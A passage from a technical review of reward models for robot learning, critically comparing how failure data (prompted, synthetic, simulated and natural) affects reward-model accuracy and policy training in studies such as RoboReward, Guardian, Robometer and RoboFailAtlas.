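A reward model can get better at ranking attempts while scoring good ones either higher or lower. Suppose GVL gives a good attempt 80 and a bad one 85. Failure examples might change those scores to 85 and 30, or to 45 and 30. Both changes correct the order, but with a pass mark of 50, the second also rejects the good attempt. Tian and colleagues evidently saw this risk, since their prompt warns GPT-5 not to hallucinate failures, but they did not measure how often it happened.

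The examples also come from the test tasks. For Dopamine, which needs a picture of the finished task, Tian and colleagues took the picture from a successful attempt and removed that attempt from the evaluation. They describe no such precaution for the failure examples. If an attempt appears both in the prompt as an example of bad behaviour and among the attempts to rank, the prompt reveals part of the answer. The text condition used comments on the same tasks and barely helped, so such a leak does not always help the model. But the dense-reward condition gives the model more information, including frames of a particular attempt, low rewards for it, and an order that a human preference helped to select.

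Even without the repeated attempts, the remaining examples would show the same objects, often from the same camera angle. This setting is realistic for a developer who has watched a robot fail at a task and wants to score its next attempts at that task, but the results are a poor guide to how the reward model would handle a new one.

The experiment also does not separate the effect of failures from the effect of examples in general. Ma and colleagues had already found that GVL improves when its prompt includes scored videos, even videos of other tasks or of human hands. Tian and colleagues do not report the natural control, a comparison with an equal number of scored successes.

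Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later built *Yuheng*, which puts keyframes from one successful demonstration into the prompt, each with a progress value $p_i$. For a new frame, the model outputs a probability $\pi_i$ of matching each keyframe, and its score is the weighted average $\sum_i \pi_i p_i$. The demonstration sets the scale for progress, because the instruction "close the drawer" doesn't specify whether touching the handle counts as 20% or 60%. On a benchmark with a balanced mix of outcomes, the larger version beat earlier specialised reward models by more than 10 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also trained the model on failed and clumsy attempts, so the result supports using both the demonstration and those attempts but doesn't show how much each contributed.

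The gains on the hardest task types also come from few tasks. Thirty pouring tasks with at most six attempts each give no more than 450 pairs, and pairs from the same task share a scene and an evaluator. At an accuracy of 0.6, the standard error would be 0.02 if all 450 pairs were independent and 0.09 if each task counted as a single observation. A gain of 10% is convincing if the standard error is 0.02 but could easily be luck if it is 0.09.

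The largest gap is that GPT-5 was given failures in its prompts, not trained on them, so its parameters never changed. Training on failures changes every later answer, so it can do more good or more harm than a prompt, which affects only one answer.

Fine-tuning a model to detect robot failures can make it worse at telling them from successes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The five models that had been fine-tuned to detect robot failures all had lower balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures) than the general-purpose models they started from, by 0.2 to 8.8 percentage points. One of the five, Guardian, beat its starting model on two test sets from its own developers, but on the other eleven it scored 0.596 and its starting model scored 0.639.

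Another specialist model, RoboFAC-7B, rejected nearly everything. On clips from its developers' own dataset, it labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. This didn't show in its published accuracy of 80.6%, because about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures, so a model that always answered "failure" would have scored about the same. As a reward model, it would produce almost no false positives, but it would also rarely reward a success.

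None of this refutes Tian and colleagues' call for failures that are more varied and closer to human judgement than those in existing datasets, but it does mean that their prompting result can't substitute for a training result.

### Four other explanations

Tian and colleagues consider four alternatives to their view that missing failure data is the main problem.

Tian and colleagues argue that web data is a poor substitute for robot failures labelled with human judgements, even though it already exposes vision-language models to many accidents and failures. *FailBench* offers some evidence that web data may be enough, since all but the smallest of the six general-purpose models beat every specialist. But the best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.77, or about one wrong judgement in four. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of another strong model,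 Gemma-4-31B, and found that it often included the crucial doubt but still concluded that the attempt was a success. In one case, the reasoning considered whether a toy at the mouth of a drawer was in the drawer or just at it, without resolving the question. This was an informal reading of a small share of the errors, but it fits the over-optimism that Tian and colleagues describe.

The problem may be that video leaves out force, touch and sound, which a reward model may need to tell whether a peg is fully seated. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge the same attempts accurately without these signals. The comparison is not quite fair, because RoboArena's evaluators set up the scene and run the robot themselves. They don't feel the forces in the gripper, but they can see and hear much more than a model can get from a few video frames.

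*FailBench* suggests that visibility matters a good deal. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depended on contact. When Navasardyan and colleagues cropped each video to the area that decided the outcome, Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797 overall, and from 0.74 to 0.81 on 100 clips from RoboArena. The RoboArena gain is close to what Tian and colleagues got from failure frames on simple tasks, though the two measures differ and 100 clips is a small sample. Cropping required no failure examples. A fairer test would have people rank the attempts from the same frames the reward model receives. If they still did well, information missing from the frames could not explain the model's errors.

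A third alternative is to estimate uncertainty instead of collecting failures, which is expensive and sometimes dangerous. Tian and colleagues object, as described earlier, that nobody can calibrate a false-positive rate without examples of bad outcomes. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector built only from successes. It learns what a policy's observations and actions look like in successful demonstrations and raises an alarm when a new attempt differs from them by more than a threshold, which is also set using successful attempts. With the best-performing score for each task, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots.

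So a detector can catch many failures without training on any. But its guarantee, like the one in *SAFE*, covers only false alarms, and Xu and colleagues needed failed attempts to measure how many failures it missed. The detector also tended to flag unfamiliar situations as failures. On real robots, when the researchers changed the towel's colour or crumpled it beforehand and kept the old threshold, most versions of the detector got worse, and some flagged nearly every attempt, including successful ones. Setting a new threshold for each situation helped, but that requires successful attempts from each situation.

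Tian and colleagues reasonably point out that routine testing already produces failures, so the first step in collecting them is to stop discarding them. They also suggest that failures on which current models are uncertain may be especially worth collecting. If so, uncertainty estimates would help choose the data.

The last alternative is to write the reward as a rule that a computer can check. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time, could express the instruction about the lid as

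$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(d_{\text{lid, bowl}} > 0\big)$$

which means that the distance between lid and bowl stays above zero at every moment. A rule like this needs no failure data and is easy to inspect. Tian and colleagues reply that such rules have been hard to extend to the variety of ordinary tasks, and expect them to complement learned rewards. The rule also has to get the distance from somewhere. If it comes from a vision model that can't tell whether two objects are touching, the rule will pass the same collisions that GVL did, and the developer is back to needing examples of lids that hit bowls.

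## Making failures out of successful robot recordings: RoboReward and DenseReward

Few recordings show failures such as a lid hitting a bowl, because people record robots mainly to give other robots examples to imitate. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million recordings from 22 types of robot, consists mostly of successful demonstrations. Tian and colleagues note that teams often discard or withhold the failures that do happen. Collecting new ones is slow and risky, and Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, point out that somebody also has to label them. Several groups have therefore tried to turn the successful recordings they already have into negative examples.

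### Playing a success backwards

Zhang and colleagues alter the video. They pick a random frame $i$ in a recording of $T$ frames, drop everything after it and append the $k$ frames before it in reverse order. The target score climbs until frame $i$ and then falls:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rewind}} = \sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R_\theta(o_{1:t}, z) - \frac{t}{T}\Big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R_\theta([o_{1:i},\, o_{i-1:i-t}], z) - \frac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2$$

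The square brackets contain the video up to frame $i$, followed by $t$ reversed frames. If a 16-frame video plays forward to frame 10 and then backwards for four frames, the target rises to 10/16 (0.63) and falls back to 6/16 (0.38). Four in five training videos are partly reversed this way. In a tenth of those, only the last three frames run backwards, to imitate an attempt that nearly succeeds.

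Some reversed videos show physically impossible events, such as nuts flying off a plate and back into the cup a robot poured them from. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because a real robot will never produce such a video, so the reward model will never have to score one. That seems right, but the model also learns nothing from these videos about what a spill looks like.

To test the reward model on real mistakes, they trained policies from scratch on 17 simulated tasks that the reward model had not seen. For each task they saved two failures, two near-successes and two successes. The model's ordering of these three groups had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the correct ordering, but only 0.56 when they trained the model without reversed videos. So the reversed videos helped the model judge unscripted failures. Removing paraphrased instructions from the training data also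 lowered the correlation, to 0.62. Since paraphrases have nothing to do with failure, some of the benefit may come from more varied training data of any kind.

### Changing the instruction or stopping early

*RoboReward* keeps the video and changes the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the video shows a success at that task and a failure at many others. The reward model has to give each pair of video and instruction a score from 1 to 5, based on the final state:

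| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the instruction has changed |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | Right object and right place, but one minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

Language models write the new instructions in four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini looks at one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
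2. It plans a different way of falling short for each score from 1 to 4.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3, writes one instruction for each score.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions and scores against the video and the rubric, and the pipeline discards whatever fails.

The pepper video scores 5 with its original instruction. With "Clean the pot on the stove", it scores 1 because the robot cleaned nothing. "Place pepper in the shelf" gets partial credit because the robot handled the pepper. A score of 4 requires an instruction that the video fails only in a detail, such as "Put the pepper upright in the pot" if the pepper ended up on its side. In the validation step, GPT-5 mini should accept "clean the pot" with a score of 1 but reject it with a score of 3. It should also reject an instruction about a carrot if no carrot appears in the video.

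The researchers also cut successful videos short at an early, a middle and a late point, and keep the original instruction. A clip of the pepper video might end with the pepper in the gripper above the pot. The clips go through the same validation.

The rubric limits what a model can learn from these negatives. It compares only the final state with the instruction, so toppling a bowl on the way doesn't lower the score unless the instruction mentions the bowl. The validation prompt also lets the checker treat releasing an object as a minor requirement, so an attempt that ends with the object still in the gripper can score a 4.

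### Where the synthetic negatives helped

The full training set has 45,072 examples. Most come from Open X-Embodiment, as original successes or altered copies, but 7,337 are attempts from RoboArena, which include natural failures with human scores. To test what the synthetic negatives contribute, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, on three versions of the data. The table gives the mean absolute error on the 1-to-5 scale, so lower is better.

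| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| None (off-the-shelf model) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Everything except clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No synthetic negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Over the whole benchmark, the model trained without synthetic negatives did much worse than the model with no training. A likely reason is that every Open X-Embodiment recording in its training data had a score of 5, while all the failures came from the one type of robot in RoboArena. The model could fit these data by giving high scores to all other types of robot, much like the constant "success" model described earlier.

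The synthetic negatives didn't help on RoboArena's natural attempts. The three trained models' errors are within 0.016 of each other, and the model without synthetic negatives has the lowest. But all three had trained on natural failures from RoboArena. No model trained on the synthetic negatives alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have helped a developer with no natural failures.

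The improvement on the whole benchmark is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the benchmark comes from the same pipeline as the training negatives. Of the 2,831 test examples, 1,831 are Open X-Embodiment recordings with original or altered instructions and endings. The tasks in them are new to the model, but it saw the same kinds of failure in training. RoboArena makes up 35% of the test examples but only 4% of the overall score, which is an equally weighted average of 23 subsets.

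A person checked every test example, which guards against wrong labels. However, the checker saw GPT-5 mini's explanation of the score before deciding, and the researchers discarded examples on which the two disagreed, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. The error also doesn't show whether a model's scores were too high or too low. The model without synthetic negatives probably scored failures too high, but the researchers report no false-positive or false-negative rates for any of the three versions.

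### Training a robot with the scores

RoboReward 8B, the larger version of the reward model, has a benchmark error of 0.665. The researchers used it to train a robot arm on two new tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. For comparison, they trained the same policy with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and with rewards from a person.

| Source of rewards | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
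|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward 8B clearly gave useful rewards, even allowing for the small number of trials. Each percentage comes from 20 attempts, so a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

The results don't isolate the effect of the synthetic negatives, because RoboReward 8B and Gemini differ in many other ways. A fair test would train the robot using a version of RoboReward 8B trained without synthetic negatives, but the researchers did not run one. RoboReward 8B had also trained on 3,826 examples of the same type of arm, so the results may not carry over to an unfamiliar robot.

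There is indirect evidence that the lower error matters. In simulation, the researchers trained policies with reward models of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and policy performance. But those reward models differed mainly in how long they had trained. A model that lacks negatives may make errors that a policy can exploit more easily, and the earlier experiments with corrupted verifiers showed how much exploitable errors matter.

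### Staging failures in a simulator

Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *DenseReward* that a shortened or relabelled success never contains a missed grasp, a collision or a dropped object. They create these events in a simulator, where a planner moves an arm through five phases (reach, grasp, lift, move and place) and they disrupt it at a chosen point. Each outcome has its own target curve, which gives the reward model a score for every frame.

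| Outcome | How the researchers cause it | Target reward |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Switch off collision avoidance | Rises until the collision, then decays |
| Miss | Shift the grasp point so that the gripper closes on air | Rises until the missed grasp, then decays |
| Fall | Add random rotations while the arm carries the object | Rises until the drop, then decays |
| Jitter | Add small random movements to the joints | Reduced throughout |
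| Recovery | Cause a collision, then plan a clear path | Drops, then climbs again |

A disruption doesn't always cause the intended failure. A gripper with a shifted grasp point sometimes catches the object anyway, and labelling that attempt a failure would teach the reward model to give good grasps low scores. Automatic checks discard such cases. For example, an attempt counts as a "miss" only if the object has barely moved, and as a "fall" only if the arm was holding the object beforehand.

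The reward model had a mean absolute error of 0.0809 on a scale from 0 to 1 when its training data included failures, and 0.1312 when it didn't. This large difference can't all be credited to the failures that Fang and colleagues staged in simulation, because they removed every failure from the training data, including 1,486 from real robots and 5,921 from a different simulator. Their own simulated collisions, misses and falls make up only about half of the failures removed. If they didn't add successes to replace them, the model trained without failures also had less than half as many episodes to learn from.

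The test attempts come from the same four sources as the training data. The error was at most 0.081 in each of the three simulators and 0.259 on real video. RoboReward 8B had a higher error of 0.484 on the same real videos, but it was trained to score whole attempts, without Fang and colleagues' rules for how a reward should decay after a failure.

Fang and colleagues then added the frame-by-frame scores to a reinforcement learning method that already received a signal for completing the task. Over ten trials per task, success rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups (two more successes) and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket (three more). As with RoboReward, no robot learned from the version of the reward model that was trained without failures.

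### Do altered successes prepare a model for natural failures?

Tian and colleagues go further than Fang in their objection. They doubt that any failure made from a successful recording can reproduce the way a robot's errors compound. A simulated arm that follows a plan with one deliberate fault has much the same limitation. Whether this matters depends on how well models trained on synthetic negatives do on failures that nobody designed.

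Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) give limited evidence against the objection in *I-FailSense*. They trained a failure detector only on successful simulated videos, half of them paired with a wrong instruction of the same type, such as "lift the blue block" for a video of a robot lifting the red one. They then tested it on 400 failed attempts from another simulator, about 85% of which were physical mistakes such as a slipping grip. The detector flagged 89% of the failures, although it had never seen a physical mistake. The evidence is limited because the test contained no successes, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

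Their results on real video suggest that this is a serious problem. The detector trained only in simulation caught 83–92% of the mismatched instructions, depending on the number of cameras, but also rejected 68–71% of the successes. After the researchers trained its final layers on real recordings instead, it caught 79% of the mismatches and rejected 30–37% of the successes.

*Guardian* offers better evidence. In simulation, Pacaud and colleagues changed the robot's actions, for instance by leaving the gripper open or sending it to the wrong object. For real recordings, they changed the instruction, or replaced the final image with the first one so that the robot appeared to have done nothing. They didn't change the robot's actions in real recordings because they considered image-editing models too physically unreliable. They also removed or reordered steps in plans so that the model could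 learn to check a plan before the robot acts on it.

To see whether their simulated failures were realistic, they ran an existing policy on 92 simulated tasks and labelled three failures from each. The mix of failure types was similar to that in their dataset. They then tested the model on three collections of real footage that it had not trained on. One, UR5-Fail, includes failures from a policy running on a real arm. The table gives accuracy, averaged over plans and executions where a collection has both.

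| Altered data used in training | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Simulated only | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Real recordings only | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Either kind of data alone improved the model's results on some collections and worsened them on others, but combining the two improved results on all three by 10 to 13 points. This seems to conflict with RoboReward's results on RoboArena, perhaps because neither Guardian nor Zhang and colleagues' reward model had natural failures in its training data. Altered successes may be a useful substitute for natural failures when a developer has none, but may add little when it already has thousands from the same type of robot.

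The gains may also be narrower than the table suggests. In the *FailBench* comparison described earlier, Guardian beat its starting model on its developers' own test sets but did worse than that model on the other eleven.

Guardian also misses failures much more often than it reports false ones. Across the four test sets with labelled failure types, it accepted 91% of successful executions and caught 76% of failed ones. Pacaud and colleagues count the 9% of successes it rejected as false positives, following the convention in failure detection. In a reward model, those would be false negatives, and the false positives would be the 24% of failures it accepted. If one attempt in five succeeded, slightly more than half of the attempts it accepted would be failures. Guardian caught 96% of the attempts in which nothing had changed, which are the easiest failures to make from a recording. It caught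 only 61% of those in which the robot had moved the right object but left it in the wrong place or state.

Even so, a verifier with these error rates can be useful when it only decides whether a robot should try again. Pacaud and colleagues used Guardian to check each plan and each step of a real robot's work, with up to three retries. Over three tasks under normal conditions, the robot succeeded in 34 of 60 attempts without a verifier and 44 of 60 with Guardian. In another 60 attempts, a person moved or swapped objects while the robot worked, and Guardian raised successes from 9 to 38. The researchers also tested Guardian's starting model, which had not trained on the altered recordings. It raised successes to 25 when a person interfered but lowered them to 28 under normal conditions, because it was poor at telling successes from failures.

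## Training on robots' own failed attempts: Robometer and RoboFailAtlas

Any team that tests a robot policy ends up with recordings of real failures, so it may not need to create artificial ones from successes. But it has to decide how to score each moment of a failure, because the steady climb from 0 to 1 used for successes doesn't fit. Suppose a robot picks up a cup, carries it halfway to a shelf and drops it. The early frames show good work and the last ones show a broken cup, but the label "failed" doesn't show when the attempt went wrong. Scoring every frame by hand would be far too slow for a large collection.

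### Giving every step the lowest score

The simplest solution is to label every step of poor behaviour with the lowest reward the task allows, such as zero, as Muslimani and Taylor (2025) do in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SDP, trains the reward model on these labels before anyone gives feedback. It also adds the same steps to the policy's store of past experience and trains the policy briefly, so that people don't have to judge more of the same poor behaviour. After that, people compare pairs of clips and the reward model learns from their preferences as usual.

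The researchers added SDP to four existing methods and tested them on nine simulated robot tasks, using a program that knew the true reward in place of a person. SDP significantly improved learning speed or final performance in 23 of the 36 combinations and never significantly harmed either. The methods without SDP had access to the same poor data, so extra data alone can't explain the gains. In a study with 16 people, SDP also beat one of the four methods on two balancing tasks.

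The labels are wrong whenever a step in the poor data is a good one. Muslimani and Taylor acknowledge this bias but found it was small, because most of their data came from simulated robots moving at random, which rarely earn high rewards. Even so, a few steps in the random data from a four-legged robot had a true reward close to the maximum of 1.

The bias could be much larger with failures from a competent policy, which may do nearly everything right before making one mistake. Suppose a frame shows a firm grasp halfway through a task and deserves a score of 0.5. If seven in ten of the recordings that contain such a frame are failures, the model gets a target of 0 seven times and 0.5 three times. The squared error is smallest at the average, so the model learns to score the grasp at 0.15 instead of 0.5. The researchers didn't test failures like these. Their closest data came from half-trained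 policies on related tasks, which had reached 15–20% of a fully trained policy's performance. SDP worked about as well with those data as with random movement.

### Ranking a failure below a success

Liang and colleagues mostly avoid giving failures a score. Their reward model, Robometer, is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that learns from the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$$

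For the preference loss, Robometer receives an instruction and two videos, and predicts which video shows the better attempt. It compares the videos directly instead of scoring each one separately, as a Bradley-Terry model would. The formula is the binary classification loss given earlier, with "the first video is better" in place of "success". The worse video may be a failed attempt at the same task, a robot doing a different task, or a successful video that has been partly reversed. Every video has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

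The progress loss applies only to the first video in the pair. If that video shows a success, the target for each frame is $t/T$, and the model predicts a distribution over ten levels of progress. If the robot is doing the wrong task, the target is zero for every frame. A failed attempt at the right task normally has no progress target.

The success loss trains the model to classify each frame as "finished" or "not finished". Because unfinished frames are far more common, the loss gives the finished ones extra weight.

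When Robometer trains a policy, most of the reward comes from its progress estimate, which failed attempts seldom correct directly. Failed attempts can still influence that estimate because all three of Robometer's outputs share one network. To rank a dropped cup below a delivered one, the network has to represent the drop, and the progress estimate can use that information.

The researchers tested this by training versions of the model with parts of the recipe missing. They evaluated each version on LIBERO-90, a set of simulated household tasks, and on real robots in scenes that were not in the training data. "Rank correlation" in the table is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The gap is the average final score of successes minus that of failures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

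| Training | LIBERO-90: rank correlation | LIBERO-90: gap | Real scenes: rank correlation | Real scenes: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Preferences added, no failures | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Failures added as well | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.31 means about 66% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. Value-Order Correlation, the frame-order measure that Tian and colleagues criticise, would not have shown the improvement in real scenes, since it was 0.93 for the first version, 0.95 for the second and 0.94 for the third.

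The LIBERO-90 result probably overstates the value of failures. The last version trained on 1,929 failures as well as the original 1,709 successes, so it had more than twice as much data, and no version received extra successes instead. Liang and colleagues also made the failures by replaying successful demonstrations with random noise added to each action, rather than collecting a policy's own mistakes. They made the test failures the same way, so the model had already trained on that kind of failure, although the test tasks were new to it.

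The real scenes are a better test because removing the failures there changed the amount of data much less. The training set had about a million recordings, and only 13% came from sources that mix good and bad attempts. The correlation rose by 0.23 when the researchers added preferences without failures, and by only 0.10 when they added failures. In another experiment, removing the pairs that contrast better and worse attempts at the same task lowered the correlation from 0.64 to 0.59, while removing the reversed videos lowered it to 0.48. The model therefore learned something from failed attempts that it had not learned from the synthetic negatives, but the synthetic negatives contributed more. The "failed attempts" also mix simulated and real recordings, since nearly three quarters of the recordings in the mixed sources come from simulators.

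Liang and colleagues also trained policies with reward models that had and had not learned from failures, a test that was missing for RoboReward and DenseReward. On two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave, policies learned fastest with the version trained on failures, needing a quarter to half as much practice as policies that received only a success signal. The researchers repeated each run five times, but they deliberately chose tasks that a policy can eventually master with the success signal alone, so the result is about speed. It also comes from the LIBERO versions of the model, with their doubled data and failures made by adding noise.

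A large supply of failures doesn't guarantee a better reward model. The researchers briefly fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model and Robometer on RoboFAC, a dataset of 10,722 attempts, 88% of which are failures. The ordinary model ended with a rank correlation of 0.07, while Robometer's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The ordinary model might have caught up with longer training, but Robometer had already learned to compare attempts, so it could use the new failures at once.

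### From ranking attempts to passing or rejecting them

A wider gap between successes and failures doesn't show whether a model's pass mark is set correctly. Liang and colleagues tested this more directly on 100 attempts by a real robot arm (30 successes and 70 failures) at seven tasks, such as folding a towel and stirring a pot. They count a detected failure as a true positive, so the table converts their figures to the terms used for reward models. It also adds the balanced accuracy calculated from those figures.

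| Model | Failures passed (false positives) | Successes rejected (false negatives) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the robot's own policy | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| RoboReward-4B | 31% | 37% | 66% |
| Robometer | 23% | 30% | 74% |
| VLAC | 5% | 90% | 53% |

VLAC is a model that controls robots and estimates how much progress they make between two frames. It has by far the lowest false-positive rate of the five, but only because it rejects nearly everything. If one attempt in five succeeds, then out of 1,000 attempts VLAC would reward 20 successes and 40 failures, so two thirds of its rewards would go to failures. Robometer would reward 140 successes and 184 failures, which lowers that share to about 57% and leaves 60 successes unrewarded instead of 180. If the errors were random, the gap $J$ that determines the speed of learning would be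 0.05 for VLAC and 0.47 for Robometer.

Some of VLAC's false alarms may come from the detection rule. For Robometer, the researchers flag a failure when predicted progress falls over a window of a few frames, unless the model also predicts success. A jumpy progress estimate could trigger such a rule even while the robot is doing well. The test also has only 30 successes, so each one moves the rejection rate by more than three percentage points.

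The researchers' main measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. They report 0.81 for Robometer and 0.16 for VLAC, but the two numbers aren't comparable. VLAC caught every failure on three tasks but has an F1 score of 0 on them, which is possible only if its score measures how well it recognises successes. If it were calculated for failures, VLAC's score would also be about 0.81. A detector that flagged all 100 attempts as failures would get 0.82, so F1 is a poor guide when most attempts fail.

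A later test by an outside researcher also suggests that Robometer is better at ranking attempts than at classifying them as successes or failures. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, ran it on 459 attempts from the real scenes that Robometer's developers had collected. Its AUC was 0.82, but its balanced accuracy was only 60% with a success threshold of 0.5. On 268 attempts by a different robot, the figures were 0.78 and 68%. A developer could change the threshold, but would need labelled successes and failures from the new setting to choose it.

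General-purpose models did better in the same test, although they saw only four frames of each attempt and Robometer saw the whole video. GPT-6 Astra's balanced accuracy was 78% on the 459 attempts and 93% on the 268. Robometer is a small model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of its failure data. Chen's own experiment is better evidence. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on 52,598 successful and failed attempts raised its balanced accuracy from 88% to 95% on the 268 attempts, which came from a robot that was also in the training data. On the 459 attempts from other laboratories, its accuracy went from 79% to 78%, so the gain disappeared on unfamiliar data, as Guardian's did.

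### Describing each failure

A ranking used to train a reward model shows that one attempt was worse than another, but not what went wrong or when. In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide this information for a large set of natural failures. They ran a robot policy called π0.5 on 85 tasks in two test environments and kept every attempt. Of the resulting 124,354 trajectories, 85,969 (69%) were failures.

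For 29,500 of the trajectories, covering 50 tasks in a simulator, they also labelled each failure event with when it happened, what the robot was doing, what went wrong and whether the robot recovered. There are 36 types of failure, such as a slipping grasp, and 15 types of unmet condition, such as an object that is not in its container. Knocking over a bowl has its own label, which can apply even if the robot goes on to complete the task. Of the successful attempts, 379 contain at least one failure event. Robometer has no separate output for unsafe behaviour, although Liang and colleagues suggest adding one.

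To score progress, Zhao and colleagues divide each task into $P$ phases and each phase $p$ into $N_p$ steps. If $n_p$ of the steps in phase $p$ are complete and still valid at time $t$, then progress is the average share of steps done per phase:

$$A_t = \frac{1}{P}\left(\frac{n_1}{N_1} + \frac{n_2}{N_2} + \cdots + \frac{n_P}{N_P}\right)$$

Passing a block from one arm to the other has four phases: gripping the block, presenting it, handing it over and putting it down. If the robot has finished the first two phases and one of the two steps in the handover, its progress is $(1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + 0)/4 = 0.625$. Waiting or trying again doesn't add progress. A drop can cancel completed steps. In one attempt, a microphone fell after the handover, and progress went from 1 to 0 within 40 frames. This would solve the problem of the dropped cup, because the robot gets credit for the grasp until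 it loses the cup.

Labels this detailed are harder to get right. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, drafted them, and then programs, other models and people checked them. On an independently reviewed sample, two human reviewers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, and Gemini's labels matched the final human version 82.2% of the time.

The researchers trained a vision-language model on these data to predict progress $\hat{A}$, the probability of success $\hat{T}$ and the failure labels. After each short burst of actions $k$, the policy receives the reward

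$$r_k = \hat{A}_k - \hat{A}_{k-1} + d_k\hat{T}_k - p_k^{\text{type}} - d_k\,p_k^{\text{out}}$$

where $d_k$ is 1 at the end of the attempt and 0 before that. The policy gains reward when progress rises and loses it when progress falls. At the end it also earns the predicted probability of success. The last two terms are penalties for types of failure and for unmet conditions.

Both penalties are small. A type of failure is penalized only if the model gives it a score of at least 0.8 twice in a row. The penalty is then 0.025 times that score, applied once per attempt, and the penalties for all types together can total no more than 0.10. The penalty for an unmet condition is at most 0.05 and disappears if the model's estimated probability of success is 0.8 or more.

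A complete success earns about 2 points, one for progress and one for the outcome. If the reward model correctly classifies the attempt as a success but falsely detects a slipping grasp, the attempt loses at most 5% of its reward. The caps limit the harm from false alarms, whereas SDP's labels can remove all the credit for a good step.

### Did the extra detail help?

Zhao and colleagues trained the same starting policy on five simulated tasks with several kinds of reward, then tested each policy in 100 fixed scenes per task. The progress error and AUC in the table measure the reward models on a separate set of attempts.

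| Source of reward | Progress error (MAE) | AUC for success | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 38.0% |
| The simulator's own success signal | – | – | 40.8% |
| Predicted success only, from a larger training set | – | 0.997 | 38.6% |
| Predicted progress and success | 0.086 | 0.995 | 40.0% |
| Predicted progress and success, with failure penalties | 0.096 | 0.995 | 50.6% |

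The policy trained with failure penalties did much better than the others, but its reward model was slightly worse at predicting progress and no better at predicting success. More accurate scoring of outcomes therefore can't explain the gain. Training on the simulator's signal, which defines success in this test, improved the policy by less than three points.

A likelier explanation is that the penalties distinguish between attempts with the same outcome. If two attempts both fail but only one includes a wrong grasp, a success signal gives both the same reward, while the penalties lower the reward for the one with the wrong grasp. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the reward model with penalties had also trained on the failure labels, which may have improved its progress estimates, and no policy was trained on that model's predictions with the penalties switched off.

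The comparison also doesn't test whether a reward model should be trained on failures at all. About 70% of the annotated training trajectories were failures, and the model without penalties was trained on them too, but without a description of what had gone wrong. Measuring the value of the failures themselves would have required a model trained only on successes, as in Robometer's ablation.

Luck in the test scenes is unlikely to explain a 10-point difference, because the standard error is about 3 points. Luck in training is harder to rule out, since the researchers used a single random seed. Most of the advantage over the simulator's signal came from two tasks, adjusting a bottle (24 points) and pressing a stapler (15 points). With penalties, the policy trained for 100 rounds on the bottle and 50 on the stapler, but only 20 on each of the other tasks. The researchers don't list training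 lengths for the runs without penalties. If those runs were shorter, extra training could explain part of the gain.

The reward models were so accurate partly because they had trained on the same 50 tasks. Three models that had learned from failures in other settings did worse on the same test attempts. Robometer had an AUC of 0.75, DenseReward 0.64 and RoboReward-8B 0.52, barely better than chance.

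A developer who can collect only a limited number of attempts has to choose between many tasks and many attempts at each. Training on 4,739 trajectories from ten tasks gave a progress error of 0.120 on those tasks and 0.176 on all 50. Spreading the same number over all 50 tasks lowered the overall error to 0.126 but raised the error on the original ten to 0.139. Using all 23,608 training trajectories lowered both, to 0.109 on the ten tasks and 0.096 overall.

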